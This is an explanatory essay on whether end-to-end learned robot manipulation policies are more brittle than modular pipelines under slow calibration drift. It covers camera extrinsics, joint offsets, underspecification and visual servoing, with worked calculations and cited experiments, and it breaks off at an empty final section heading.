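# Whether end-to-end learned robot policies are more brittle to slow drift than modular pipelines

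## Slow drift and where a robot's assumptions are stored

A robot manipulator is a mechanical arm that picks up and moves objects, usually with a gripper and one or more cameras to guide it. To reach for a mug, its control system must relate the camera's image of the mug to the motion of the arm's joints. That relation depends on where the camera sits, how long the arm's links are, what angle a joint is actually at when its sensor reads zero, and how much rubber is left on the gripper. The hardware and its setup make up the rig, which changes with use. Slow drift is change in the robot, its calibration or its surroundings that builds up over days to years while the task stays the same.

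A modular pipeline has separate parts for perception, planning and control that pass each other defined quantities, such as an object's position in metres. An end-to-end policy is one trained network that turns camera images and other inputs directly into robot commands. Many recent end-to-end policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network already trained on images and text and take written instructions. Roboticists disagree about which design copes better with slow drift, and much of the disagreement is about where each stores its assumptions about the rig.

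### What drifts

Calibration means measuring the quantities that relate a robot's sensors, joints and surroundings to one another. The most common are a camera's extrinsics, which are its position and orientation relative to the robot. Engineers find them by hand-eye calibration, where the hand is the end of the arm and the eye is the camera. *Hand-Eye Calibration* (Horaud and Dornaika, 2023) describes the classical method, in which the arm moves between several poses and a solver finds the one fixed transform X that relates the hand's motions to the camera's in the equation AX = XB. The camera may be mounted on the wrist or fixed beside the robot.

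A hand-eye calibration stays accurate only until something in the setup shifts. *Automatic Robot Hand-Eye Calibration Enabled by Learning-Based 3D Vision* (2023) lists wear, replaced components, environmental change and vibration among the causes. *Continuous hand-eye calibration using 3D points* (2020) notes that mobile robots are especially prone because their platforms shake as they drive, and *Kalib* (2024) adds collisions between the arm and its own camera or tripod. The delay between a camera frame and the matching joint reading is also calibrated and can also drift. *SyncHeC* (2026) calls for recalibration once it drifts by more than 20 milliseconds, in which time a hand moving at half a metre per second covers a centimetre.

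Each joint also has an encoder, a sensor that measures the joint's angle, and the encoder's zero may differ from the true mechanical zero. These errors add up along the limb. In *Contact-Constrained Lower-Limb Joint-Offset Calibration for Humanoid Robots*, Lu, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that offsets of less than a degree per joint can misplace a humanoid's foot by centimetres. On one of their two robots, correcting the offsets reduced the typical discrepancy in foot height from 8.0 to 1.4 mm.

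How fast such a calibration decays depends heavily on the robot. *Efficient Data-driven Joint-level Calibration of Cable-driven Surgical Robots* (2024) reports timed measurements on the RAVEN-II, whose cables fatigue quickly. On one joint, a fine-grained correction had an error of 0.24 degrees when fresh and 0.49 degrees after the robot had stood idle for six hours. A single fixed offset was less accurate throughout, but its error barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.88 degrees. Six hours of work with a 500-gram load degraded every correction tested more than six idle hours did. An ordinary industrial arm presumably drifts far more slowly.

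The parts that touch objects also wear. Robotiq's *2F-85 & 2F-140 Instruction Manual* (2021), for a two-finger gripper common in research laboratories, prescribes a monthly inspection and new fingertips after a million grasps, or sooner if wear is visible. At one grasp every ten seconds around the clock, a million grasps take a little under four months. Softer materials can degrade sooner. The belt-driven fingers in *Belt-Finger* (2026) lost on average 7.5 percent of their payload after roughly 40 hours of moderate use. Actuators change too, so the arm moves slightly more or less than commanded. A mobile base may dock a few centimetres from where it stood last month, or someone may push the table.

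Research on fault detection classifies such changes by how they develop over time. *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot* (2023) distinguishes abrupt faults, which happen suddenly, from incipient faults, which develop gradually, and intermittent faults, which come and go. Slow drift is incipient. A kicked tripod is an abrupt fault, but it can leave the camera a few degrees off its calibrated position, just as months of sagging would. An experimenter can therefore learn something about drift by imposing a shift all at once. Such an experiment doesn't capture how hard drift is to notice, because a kick changes the success rate from one day to the next, while drift changes it so gradually that no single day gives the operator a reason to recalibrate.

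### One mug, two designs

Suppose the task is to pick a mug off a table. In a modular pipeline, a camera on the wrist photographs the table and the perception part finds the mug in the picture. The planner has no use for pixels. It needs the mug's position in the same coordinates in which it plans the arm's motion, and the conversion is:

p_world = T_ee^world · T_cam^ee · p_cam

The formula reads from right to left. The term p_cam is the position of a point on the mug in the camera's coordinates, in millimetres across, down and ahead of the lens. The system calculates it from the pixel, an estimate of depth and the known properties of the lens. T_cam^ee holds the wrist camera's extrinsics, a four-by-four table of numbers that encodes one rotation and one shift. It converts the point from the camera's coordinates to those of the end effector, the hand. T_ee^world gives the hand's position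 and orientation in the world when the camera took the picture. The system computes this from the joint angles by forward kinematics, which means following the links from the base outwards and turning at each joint by the angle its encoder measured. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a recent pipeline, uses exactly this conversion.

These terms contain everything the pipeline assumes about the rig's geometry. The extrinsics have six independent parameters, three for position and three for orientation, and are stored in a file. The link lengths and joint zeros are stored in another. A technician can print all of these values, compare them with a fresh measurement and overwrite them. When they are wrong, the formula still returns a position for the mug, with no warning.

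An end-to-end policy learns to reach the same mug from demonstrations. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to mount a camera, dock the robot at a table, steer it by hand through 50 to 100 demonstrations and then adjust a pretrained model until its commands match the demonstrator's. Every demonstration uses the same camera pose and the same base pose, so nothing in the training pushes the network to treat either as variable, and the fitted weights come to depend on both. To reach the mug, the policy still needs the relation that the pipeline writes as T_cam^ee or its equivalent, but that relation is implicit in a very large number of weights, so there is no entry that a technician could look up and replace.

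Researchers partly understand how the network converts between camera and robot coordinates. Training data typically label actions in the robot's coordinates, while the images are in the camera's, and *Grounding Actions in Camera Space* (2025) identifies this mismatch as a reason why policies generalise poorly to new camera views. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that policies without access to the extrinsics (the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot) often infer the camera's pose from the static background, such as the table and floor, which works until the camera or the workspace shifts. Most of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot recordings, don't include camera extrinsics, according to *View-Invariant Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Novel View Synthesis* (2024).

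### A camera turned by two degrees

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Take a fixed camera on a stand, with the mug 0.6 m away. The pipeline now needs only one stored transform, from camera to robot base. Over some months the mount turns by 2 degrees and nobody updates the file. The mug appears 2 degrees from its proper direction, and the stored transform carries the error straight into the robot's coordinates. The displacement is

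2 × 0.6 m × sin(1°) ≈ 0.021 m,

or about 21 mm, if the mug lies at right angles to the axis of the turn. The same lever acts when the robot's base turns instead of the camera. Li and colleagues put the cost at about one centimetre per degree for a hand 0.6 m from the base.

Whether an error of 21 mm matters depends on how much room the object leaves between the fingers. Robotiq's 2019 manual gives the 2F-85 an opening of 85 mm. An object 60 mm wide leaves 12.5 mm on each side, so a 21 mm error along the closing direction brings one finger down on top of the object. A block 40 mm wide leaves 22.5 mm, and the fingers just clear it. The simulated hand in *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a robustness benchmark by Cui, Wang and colleagues, opens to 79 mm, which leaves only 19.5 mm on each side of the same block, so the grasp fails. The arithmetic also suggests that drift need not cause a steady decline in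 performance. For the 60 mm object, drift has little effect up to about 1.2 degrees because the error stays within the margin, but the grasp fails soon after that. Other errors, such as those in the depth estimate, use up some of the margin beforehand.

No similar calculation exists for the end-to-end policy. By Li and colleagues' figures, a 5-degree turn moves the target by 21 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide, so a 2-degree turn should move it by about 8. How the arm responds depends on what the network learned in training, and one has to run the robot to find out. If the network steers by the gap between gripper and mug in the image, the turn may hardly affect it, since both have moved together. If it has learned to match positions in the image to positions on the table, the arm will miss.

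### Looking once and looking again

A system works in open loop if it makes a plan and carries it out without looking again, and in closed loop if it keeps looking and correcting. Closed-loop correction can reduce errors caused by drift. Suppose the hand is 300 mm from the mug and a stale calibration sends every motion 2 degrees off course. If the system makes the whole reach without looking again, the hand ends about 10 mm to one side. If it then looks again and moves the remaining 10 mm, the same 2 degrees leaves the hand less than half a millimetre off. This only works for errors that the new picture reveals. If the system misplaces the mug by 21 mm because the camera has turned, it will make the same error with a second picture from that camera, unless it compares the mug with the gripper in the same image.

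Learned policies usually run in closed loop, but they don't take a new observation before every command. They issue action chunks, which are short runs of commands computed from one observation of the scene. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) calls this the de facto standard for policies that learn end to end from demonstrations. The VLA that Shen and colleagues compare with their pipeline, TiPToP, runs at 15 commands a second in chunks of 15, so each chunk covers a second of motion. The robot can execute only part of a chunk before the policy observes the scene again. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates the prediction horizon, the number of commands in a chunk, from the execution horizon, the number the robot executes before the next observation. While the robot executes those commands, even a closed-loop policy gets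 no new information about the scene. TiPToP observes the scene once and executes its whole plan in open loop, but Shen and colleagues note that it could be made to close the loop, so open-loop execution is a design choice that modularity does not require.

Commands can also be absolute or delta. An absolute action specifies a pose for the hand or joints to reach, while a delta action specifies a movement from the current pose. In more than 13,000 trials on real robots, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, found that delta actions consistently performed better. They also warn that noise, delay and tracking errors can accumulate under delta control. If each command in a chunk is measured from the one before, the worst-case error grows with chunk length k as roughly (2k + 1)/π, which is a factor of about ten for 15 commands.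 Measuring every command from the pose at the start of the chunk avoids this growth. Cui and colleagues similarly hypothesize that, under calibration faults, an arm can keep correcting toward a fixed absolute goal, whereas a delta policy's errors may accumulate.

### Faults that a camera can and cannot show

Cui and colleagues also distinguish observable faults from latent ones. A fault is observable if it changes at least one camera image when the arm and objects are held still. A latent fault changes none of the images and shows only in how the arm moves or in proprioception, the robot's measurements of its joint angles or hand position. A twisted camera mount and a shifted base are observable. Latent faults include a command frame that has rotated relative to the camera, an arm that overshoots every command by 10 percent, and a control loop that runs at the wrong rate. Worn gripper pads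 fall in between because they are visible only in a close view from the wrist camera.

A joint's zero-point error is latent under this definition, because an image of a motionless arm does not depend on the arm's encoder readings. The error makes the controller drive the joint to the wrong angle, and it also gives the wrong angle as input to the planner or network that plans the motion.

An observable fault can still be hard to notice. When the robot's base moves by 5 cm, every object moves by 5 cm in the robot's own coordinates, but the view from a camera beside the table barely changes apart from the arm. The hand position that the robot reports doesn't reveal the shift either, because the robot measures it from its own base. Still, the image contains information about an observable fault, and a network could in principle learn to use it. Detecting a latent fault requires comparing the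 motion that the system commanded with the motion that took place.

### Learned parts in pipelines, stored numbers in policies

A modular pipeline can be made of learned parts. Shen and colleagues build theirs largely from trained networks: one estimates depth, another proposes grasps, a third outlines objects, and a vision-language model identifies which objects the instruction refers to. The system is modular because these networks pass each other quantities with a defined meaning.

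Some learned policies also use explicit camera extrinsics, as modular pipelines do. Jiang and colleagues supply them to an otherwise end-to-end policy by giving it each pixel's line of sight in space. Policies that use three-dimensional point clouds need extrinsics to place the points. Such policies share both the strength and the weakness of a modular pipeline. A project at Carnegie Mellon University describes how a yaw error of a few degrees misaligns the point cloud with the robot, so the policy reaches for objects where there are none.

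A pipeline also depends on things that are not explicitly represented in it. The conversion formula has no term for the friction of the gripper pads, and a grasp planner that works well with fresh rubber may have no setting for worn rubber. So it seems better to ask whether each assumption is stored as a number, fitted into weights, or perhaps never represented than to ask whether the whole system is learned.

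### Three things "brittle" can mean

People who call a system brittle under drift may mean any of three things. One is sensitivity, or how far the success rate falls per degree or centimetre of change. This drop has to be measured against nominal success, the success rate with the rig unchanged from training, because a system that starts low has less to lose. It also depends on the task. In their work on shifted poses, Li and colleagues have a robot drop a lemon into a basket and slide a slice of toast into a toaster. A camera rotation that is harmless in the lemon task may cause the toast task to fail.

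Another complaint is that the system fails without warning. A stored calibration helps because engineers can use the extrinsics to predict where the gripper should appear in the image, then compare that with where it does appear. But someone has to build this check and act on the result. Without it, a modular pipeline gives no more warning of drift than an end-to-end network does.

The remaining complaint is about how much work it takes to correct for drift. A pipeline may need only recalibration. Shen and colleagues report that theirs can be deployed on a supported robot in under an hour, with camera calibration as the only setup. For a policy trained in the usual way, the direct remedy is another round of demonstrations and training. If the camera has turned, a person can sometimes turn it back, which fixes the problem for either system.

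The system that tolerates more drift may not be the one that gives earlier warning or recovers faster. For example, a policy might lose no performance at 2 degrees of drift and then collapse without warning at 10, while a pipeline might fail at 2 degrees but be working again an hour later. If a technician is nearby, the pipeline's failure is a nuisance. In a private home, the robot may stay broken, because users there are, according to *Kalib*, often unwilling or even unable to carry out a strict calibration.

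## The view that learned policies hide assumptions a pipeline would expose

The case against end-to-end policies on long-lived robots draws on an older defence of building machines from separate parts. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, a 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year. He accepts that end-to-end models will eventually win, but argues that only robots already at work can close this gap. To make those robots reliable enough to sell, he says, companies should combine learning with methods based on geometry and physics. Engineers can divide such a system into modules, each of which can be "tested, fixed, or fine-tuned independently". The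 parcel sorters made by Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, work this way. They have handled more than 100 million packages, but still drop one a few times an hour and need a person to step in.

The editorial doesn't mention drift, but the worry about drift is close to one that Leslie Kaelbling raised in a public debate in May 2025. "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't," she said, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Kaelbling is also an author of TiPToP, the modular pipeline introduced above. Companies disagree as well. In Foxglove's *Structure or Scale*, a panel at a conference for robotics developers, engineers from Generalist, Dexterity and Robot.com discussed how much structure to build in. Generalist argues in *beyond world models* (2026) that with enough data and compute, "training from scratch always wins".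 That claim is about where capability comes from, and doesn't address who would notice drift such as a sagging camera mount.

Proponents of pipelines argue that a policy trained on one rig sees the same camera pose and actuator response in every demonstration, so it can fit the data without representing either one separately. Many different networks fit such data equally well but behave differently once the pose or response drifts. In the proponents' view, none of these networks contains a value for either one that a technician could check against a measurement, so drift first appears as failed tasks. Repairing the policy then requires new data or retraining, whereas a technician can correct a pipeline by changing one number.

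### A constant that training never isolates

The argument starts from Li and colleagues' claim that the policy "silently bakes both" the camera pose and the base pose into its weights. We can use a toy example to check how much of this claim follows from the training data.

Take a single direction across the table. A fixed camera sees the mug at pixel column u and the gripper at column g, and it relates columns to metres by x = s·u + b, where s is metres per pixel and b depends on where the camera points. The arm reports its hand position as q. The motion still needed, d, is the mug's position minus the hand's, and a network could compute it in either of two ways:

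d = (s·u + b) − q, using the reported hand position

d = s·(u − g), using the image alone

As long as the camera stays put, s·g + b equals q in every frame of every demonstration. Both formulas therefore fit the data perfectly, and so does any blend that gives a weight λ to the image-only formula and 1 − λ to the other. Now let the camera turn, so that both columns shift by δ pixels. The blend is wrong by

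(1 − λ)·s·δ.

For the 2-degree turn in the earlier mug example, s·δ is about 21 mm. A network with λ = 0 misses by about 21 mm, one with λ = 0.5 misses by about 10 mm, and one with λ = 1 doesn't miss. The demonstrations contain no information about λ, however many there are.

So the premise is sound, but "baked in" describes only some of the networks that fit the data. A network with λ = 1 has no separate entry for b because it doesn't use b. From the outside, it looks the same as a network that depends on the old value, and one has to move the camera to tell them apart. When Li and colleagues did this, smaller shifts did not reduce the performance of a widely used public VLA, though larger ones did. They attribute its tolerance of the smaller shifts to its wrist camera and to training on cropped and rotated images.

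Actuator response merges with the other assumptions in the same way. If the arm travels γ metres for every metre commanded, a demonstrator who watches the arm will compensate, and the network learns to command d/γ to move it a distance d. Its weights then contain s/γ as a single factor, and nobody can recover s and γ separately by inspecting the weights.

Varying the camera during data collection can do harm of its own if the viewpoint varies together with something else. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a VLA called π0 on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first task. The network had tied the action to the viewpoint and ignored the words. For two sets of recordings that share neither viewpoints nor tasks,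 they express the strength of the association, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and of tasks within each set, measured as entropy in bits. With one viewpoint and one task per set, C is 0 and the association is complete. With four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely tasks per set, C is 8 and the association falls to one third. A laboratory that adds tasks over a year while its camera mount sags would collect data of this kind, with old tasks seen from the old angle and new tasks from the new one. The two angles would be far closer together than in the experiment, so the effect might well be weaker.

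### Networks that agree until the camera changes

The undetermined λ is a small example of a general problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. They distinguish this from the more familiar case in which the data themselves are misleading, which should produce the same defect each time the procedure is run. When a procedure is underspecified, the defect can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights.

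D'Amour and colleagues give an example that involves no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 per day with a D of 5 days gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 days. D'Amour and colleagues show that parameter pairs that fit the early counts identically can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Both parameters are named and anyone can inspect them, as in a pipeline, but the early data still don't determine their values. The same problem arises in robots. Li and colleagues point out that a picture of the arm determines the camera's pose relative to the base but can't show which of the two has moved.

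The example closest to a drifting camera comes from medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The networks' scores varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave risk estimates that were about equally trustworthy on the familiar cameras but differed markedly in trustworthiness on the new one.

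Robot policies trained the same way but with different random seeds can also behave differently. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four copies of SmolVLA, a small VLA, with different seeds on the same 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. Their errors in predicting a human's actions on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1 percent. On the robot, they got the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. The room was dimmer than during the demonstrations, so the copies may have coped differently with a mild change of surroundings, but the experiment can't isolate that cause. ACT, a policy that takes no written instructions, showed no differences between seeds beyond chance. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained with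 some seeds learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but needed timing that the real gripper couldn't match reliably.

This is decent evidence that identical data can produce robots with different weaknesses, but it is less convincing about drift, because the eye-disease networks don't control robots and Cowling never moved a camera. The direct test would be to train policies from several seeds on one rig, turn the camera by 2 degrees and compare them. Pipeline sceptics can reply that if some of the networks that fit the data tolerate the change, an engineer can look for those and deploy them. *Emergent Dexterity* did roughly this by adding noise to the actions in simulation and keeping the policy that performed best. Performance under this noise correlated well with performance on the real robot.

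### Nothing to compare with a measurement

Shen and colleagues say one of TiPToP's main strengths is that they can trace a failure to one of its parts, which they call "difficult to do for an end-to-end policy". *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a review of self-driving systems, similarly says that well-defined quantities between a modular system's parts make it easier to find the part that went wrong.

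Engineers can identify which part of a pipeline failed without identifying the cause. Shen and colleagues reviewed logs and images by hand and sorted TiPToP's failures into grasping, object shape reconstruction, the vision-language model and the planner, with no category for calibration. Stale extrinsics would most likely appear as a missed grasp and be counted as a grasping failure, even though the grasping module had received the wrong position from elsewhere. An engineer could then spend a week improving the grasp network without fixing the problem.

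Still, the end-to-end policy gives its developers less to check. They usually watch the error on held-out demonstrations, which Cowling found to be a poor guide to performance on the robot. The policy with the lowest error in the study failed in 107 of 110 attempts, mostly because the arm never left its rest pose. Demonstrations can't reveal that failure, since the human demonstrator always moved. (The policy also had an easier test than some others, because its error covered a shorter stretch of future motion.) Recorded demonstrations can't reveal drift either, because they were made before the rig changed. If developers rerun the test a year later with the same weights, they will get the same score, however far the camera has turned.

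One reply is to give the policy the missing number as an input. Jiang and colleagues supplied the camera's pose, which raised ACT's success on a simulated lifting task from 33.6 to 60.6 percent across varied viewpoints. Supplying the line of sight for every pixel helped, but supplying the camera's extrinsics as one extra input token brought no observable benefit. The method also doesn't help a policy whose demonstrations all share one camera pose. As Li and colleagues note, the added input is then constant throughout training, so the network can't learn what a different value would mean. A policy can therefore have a calibration that people can check, but its developers must vary and measure the camera poses while they collect data.

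### One number or a new round of demonstrations

When a camera turns slightly, a learned policy seems to take much more work to repair than a pipeline. To prepare a real arm for four tasks, Li and colleagues used 50 human-steered demonstrations per task, then 8,000 training steps. Repeating all of that would be a lot of work to correct a 2-degree turn, whereas a pipeline's owner would run a calibration routine and overwrite six parameters.

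The comparison assumes that the drift affects something the pipeline stores and that somebody already knows which number is wrong. A pipeline may have no stored value for gripper pad wear, so an engineer has to diagnose the problem and then add a term or tune a threshold. More demonstrations with the worn gripper could teach a learned policy to squeeze harder or grasp lower without anyone working out why. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) makes the related complaint that modular systems lack a unified way to fine-tune their underlying models on continuous robot actions when the models' built-in reasoning falls short. Retraining is expensive, but it is a general remedy that a pipeline may lack.

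A policy also doesn't always need retraining. Li and colleagues keep the weights fixed and transform the camera image and the arm's reported position to match the original setup. Their method relies on a measurement of the camera's pose from before data collection, so the system again depends on an explicit pose value, stored outside the network.

### What a pipeline leaves unstated

TiPToP also shows how many assumptions a pipeline can contain. It treats the largest flat surface in view as the table. It discards a proposed grasp if the nearest object point lies beyond a set distance. Its controller has manually tuned gains that keep the hand within 5 mm of the planned path, because an error of less than a centimetre can spoil a grasp. When Shen and colleagues moved the system to another arm with an infrared stereo camera, the depth estimates became noisier, especially on transparent and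 shiny objects. The depth network still produced a depth map in the expected format, which doesn't indicate that the estimates are less reliable. All these assumptions are in the code or the choice of hardware, but people will probably notice a threshold in a source file only if they already suspect it is a problem.

Errors also travel from part to part. If TiPToP's stored extrinsics are wrong by 2 degrees, the table and every object shift together, because the system builds its whole scene from one view. The distances between them stay correct. The grasp network proposes a grasp that suits the mug's shape, and the planner finds a path, so it reports no failure. The arm then follows that path accurately to the wrong place. Every part has worked as designed, and comparing objects within the scene wouldn't reveal the error.

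A narrow interface can also discard the evidence. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* notes that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a label. On a robot, the rest of the scene might show that the gripper is not where it should be according to the stored numbers. Daniela Rus, who argued for data in the debate with Kaelbling, said more broadly that physics supplies clean models for controlled environments, but "the moment we step outside, those assumptions collapse".

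The strongest practical support for this reply comes from a robotic assembly competition. *RoCo Challenge at AAAI 2026* (2026) reports that modular pipelines dominated the simulated round, where they had perfect knowledge of the scene, but were brittle on the real bench. Small errors in the camera's lens parameters or in joint offsets propagated through the geometric calculations, and delays between perception and control often caused oscillations. VLAs coped better with sensor noise because, according to the report, they "internalize calibration offsets as part of the visual distribution". That explanation deserves some caution, since the contest entries presumably differed in much besides their architecture.

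"Internalize" and "bake in" describe the same process, and whether it helps depends on when the error arose. If a joint's zero is off by half a degree when the demonstrations begin, a pipeline that assumes no offset misplaces the hand from the start, while a policy trained on that arm learns motions that allow for the error. If the offset then grows to a full degree over the next year, the policy still allows for only half of it. The competition result therefore supports learned policies for errors present during data collection, but it is much weaker evidence about errors that develop later, as slow drift does.

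### Which claims need measuring

Two parts of the argument are points of logic. Demonstrations from a single rig, however many there are, can't determine how a policy will behave on a changed one. And nobody can check a quantity that the system doesn't contain. The usual end-to-end policy contains no extrinsics by design, though a policy that takes them as an input does. Neither point implies that the policy will fail. Training may well favour networks that steer by the gap between gripper and mug, but that depends on the particular network and data. Cui and colleagues found in simulation that the loss in performance varied widely with the type of fault and the form of the policy's commands, which nobody could have predicted from the design alone.

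Experiments should also measure how far policies trained on the same data diverge after a shift, and how much work a repair takes, including the hours spent finding which number is wrong. The case for pipelines also depends on how often people check the numbers a pipeline exposes, because exposing a stale number helps only if someone checks it.

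## The view that varied data and visual feedback make learned policies tolerant

Defenders of learned policies can accept that nobody can check a calibration value hidden in the weights, but reply that the robot may not need one. If the camera shows both the gripper and the mug, the robot can keep moving the gripper toward the mug, so a slight turn of the camera does little harm. A team at Google made this case with real robots in 2016. The team had up to 14 arms practise grasping over two months and gave the learning system no camera calibration.

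Visual feedback and varied training data could each make a learned policy tolerant of drift. Feedback corrects errors while the robot moves, because each new image shows the error that remains after the last motion. Varied data works during training. If the cameras and grippers differ across the data, a network that relies on one fixed camera pose will fit the data badly. A policy can have either without the other, and the evidence for feedback is older and stronger.

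### Two months of grasping

Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, collected more than 800,000 grasp attempts using between 6 and 14 robot arms of the same type at any time. Each arm had a bin of household and office objects and a camera looking over its shoulder. The camera angles differed slightly between arms. The gripper fingers wore unevenly and differed visibly in shape by the end, so the training data included some slow drift.

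The learned part is a network that takes the current camera image, an earlier image without the gripper in it, and a proposed motion of the hand. It predicts the probability that making this motion and then closing the fingers will pick something up. The proposed motion is a shift in three dimensions plus a turn about the vertical, measured from where the hand is now, in the robot's own coordinates. The network receives neither the camera extrinsics nor the arm's reported position, so the current image is its only source of information about where the hand is.

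At each of up to ten steps in an attempt, the robot recorded an image and the pose of its hand. At the end it closed the gripper and checked whether it held anything. Each step became one training example, consisting of the image, the vector from the hand's pose at that step to its final pose, and whether the attempt succeeded. About half of the data came from random motions, which succeeded 10 to 30 percent of the time. For the other half, the robots used the latest version of the network.

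A hand-written loop turns these predictions into movement. The program samples 64 candidate motions, scores them with the network, keeps the best six and samples again around those, for three rounds. If closing the gripper on the spot scores at least 90 percent as high as the best motion, the gripper closes. If it scores no more than half as high, the hand is probably far from a good grasp, so the program lifts it clear of the objects as it moves. For scores between those thresholds, the robot makes the best motion without the added lift. The program repeats this with a new picture two to five times a second. The system is not quite a pure end-to-end policy, because the search and the rules for closing and lifting are ordinary code, but the step from pixels to motion, where a pipeline would use its extrinsics, is learned.

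Levine and colleagues compared their system, which used no camera calibration, with two that did. The open-loop system had the same network architecture and training data, but it took only one image, chose the most promising patch and moved there. The hand-designed system used a depth camera, divided the scene into objects and closed the fingers across the middle of one. All the test objects were new. In one test the robot put each object back after grasping it, and in the other it emptied the bin four times. The table gives failure rates.

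| Method | Objects put back (100 attempts) | Bin emptied, first 10 grasps (40 attempts) | First 20 grasps (80 attempts) | First 30 grasps (120 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random motions | 69% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Hand-designed, calibrated | 35% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 50.8% |
| Open loop, calibrated | 43% | 27.5% | 38.7% | 33.7% |
| Network with repeated looks | 20% | 10.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

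The system without a calibration failed roughly half as often as the calibrated ones, and sometimes less. The 10 percent figure is only 4 failures in 40 attempts, so the test with 100 attempts is more reliable.

It is harder to say how much of this is about calibration. The hand-designed system's camera was about a metre from the table, too far to make out small, flat objects, and Levine and colleagues note that many practical systems avoid this problem with a camera on the wrist. The open-loop system is a fairer comparison because it used the same network design and data as the learned system with feedback. Since both were trained on varied data, the gap between them is evidence that feedback helps, but almost no evidence about variety. Nobody turned a camera after training to test the effect, so the result covers only differences that were already present while the robots collected data.

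The tolerance also required a lot of data. When trained on roughly the first quarter of the attempts, the system failed on 36.7 percent of 120 grasps, slightly more often than the open-loop system trained on all of them. With half the attempts, it failed on 25 percent. The system also still relied on numbers that resemble calibration. The program assumed a known table height, and someone set the limits of the workspace by moving the arm into each corner. If an arm's base settled by a centimetre, those numbers would become inaccurate, as other calibration values would.

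### What cancels when hand and object share a picture

A formula in Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke (2016), in *Visual Servoing*, a handbook chapter, makes it possible to work out how much of a turned camera's error drops out when a system steers by the gap between mug and gripper in the image. Let x be a point's sideways offset from the camera's axis divided by its depth. When the camera turns sideways by a small angle ω (in radians), the point's x changes by about

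(1 + x²)·ω,

however far away the point is. Put the mug on the camera's axis at a depth of 0.6 m and the gripper 180 mm to one side at the same depth, so that x is 0 for the mug and 0.3 for the gripper. A turn of 2 degrees, or 0.035 radians, displaces the mug by the equivalent of 21 mm and the gripper by about 23 mm. The gap between them is wrong by 2 mm, where the mug's position alone would be wrong by 21. Even the 2 mm disappears as the gripper closes in.

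A camera that slides sideways causes more trouble, because near things shift more in the picture than far ones. If it slides by 20 mm while the gripper is 0.5 m away and the mug 0.6 m, the apparent gap between them is wrong by about 4 mm. This error also goes to zero as the gripper reaches the mug's depth. Two things in the same place appear together in any camera's picture, however badly the camera is mounted. But with a single camera, a gripper in front of the mug along the line of sight will overlap it in the picture without touching it. Another camera or a known table height can supply the missing depth.

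None of this needs learning. Roboticists have exploited it for decades in image-based visual servoing, in which an engineer chooses features such as the corners of an object, specifies where they should appear in the image, and lets a controller drive them there. In the notation of Chaumette and colleagues, the controller commands the velocity

v = −λ·L̂⁺·e.

Here e is the error in the image, λ is the gain, which sets how fast the robot responds (not the weight λ in the earlier toy example), and L̂⁺ is an estimate of how to convert image error into motion. If L is the true relation between motion and image, the error changes at the rate −λ·L·L̂⁺·e. With a perfect estimate, L·L̂⁺ is the identity matrix and the error decays smoothly. The error still shrinks with an imperfect estimate as long as L·L̂⁺ is positive definite, meaning that every correction has some component in the right direction.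 This condition tolerates a lot of error in the estimate, and Chaumette and colleagues say that a coarse estimate of the hand-eye transform is enough. When there are more image measurements than directions of motion, as is usual, the guarantee covers only starting points near the goal. Chaumette and colleagues say this region is surprisingly large in practice, though nobody has worked out its size.

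Pose-based visual servoing loses part of this protection. It also uses repeated camera images, but it first computes where the object is in space, much as a pipeline does, and a bad calibration can bias that result every time. The protection therefore depends on which quantity the loop drives to zero, as well as how often it takes a new image.

The arm on the underwater vehicle *Victor 6000* is an extreme case of working without good calibration, because it has no joint sensors. *Controlling an uninstrumented manipulator by visual servoing* presents a way to control it with a camera that watches the arm. With no joint readings, the arm can't have a stale joint zero.

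Classical servoing usually requires someone to specify the features by hand, as Levine and colleagues point out, which is awkward with a bin of unfamiliar objects. Their network removed that requirement. But modular pipelines can benefit from feedback too. *VFAS-Grasp* (2023) adds it to a conventional grasping pipeline, using a wrist camera to steer the gripper during the final approach, and lists camera calibration errors among the causes of failed open-loop grasps.

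### Ten looks against one

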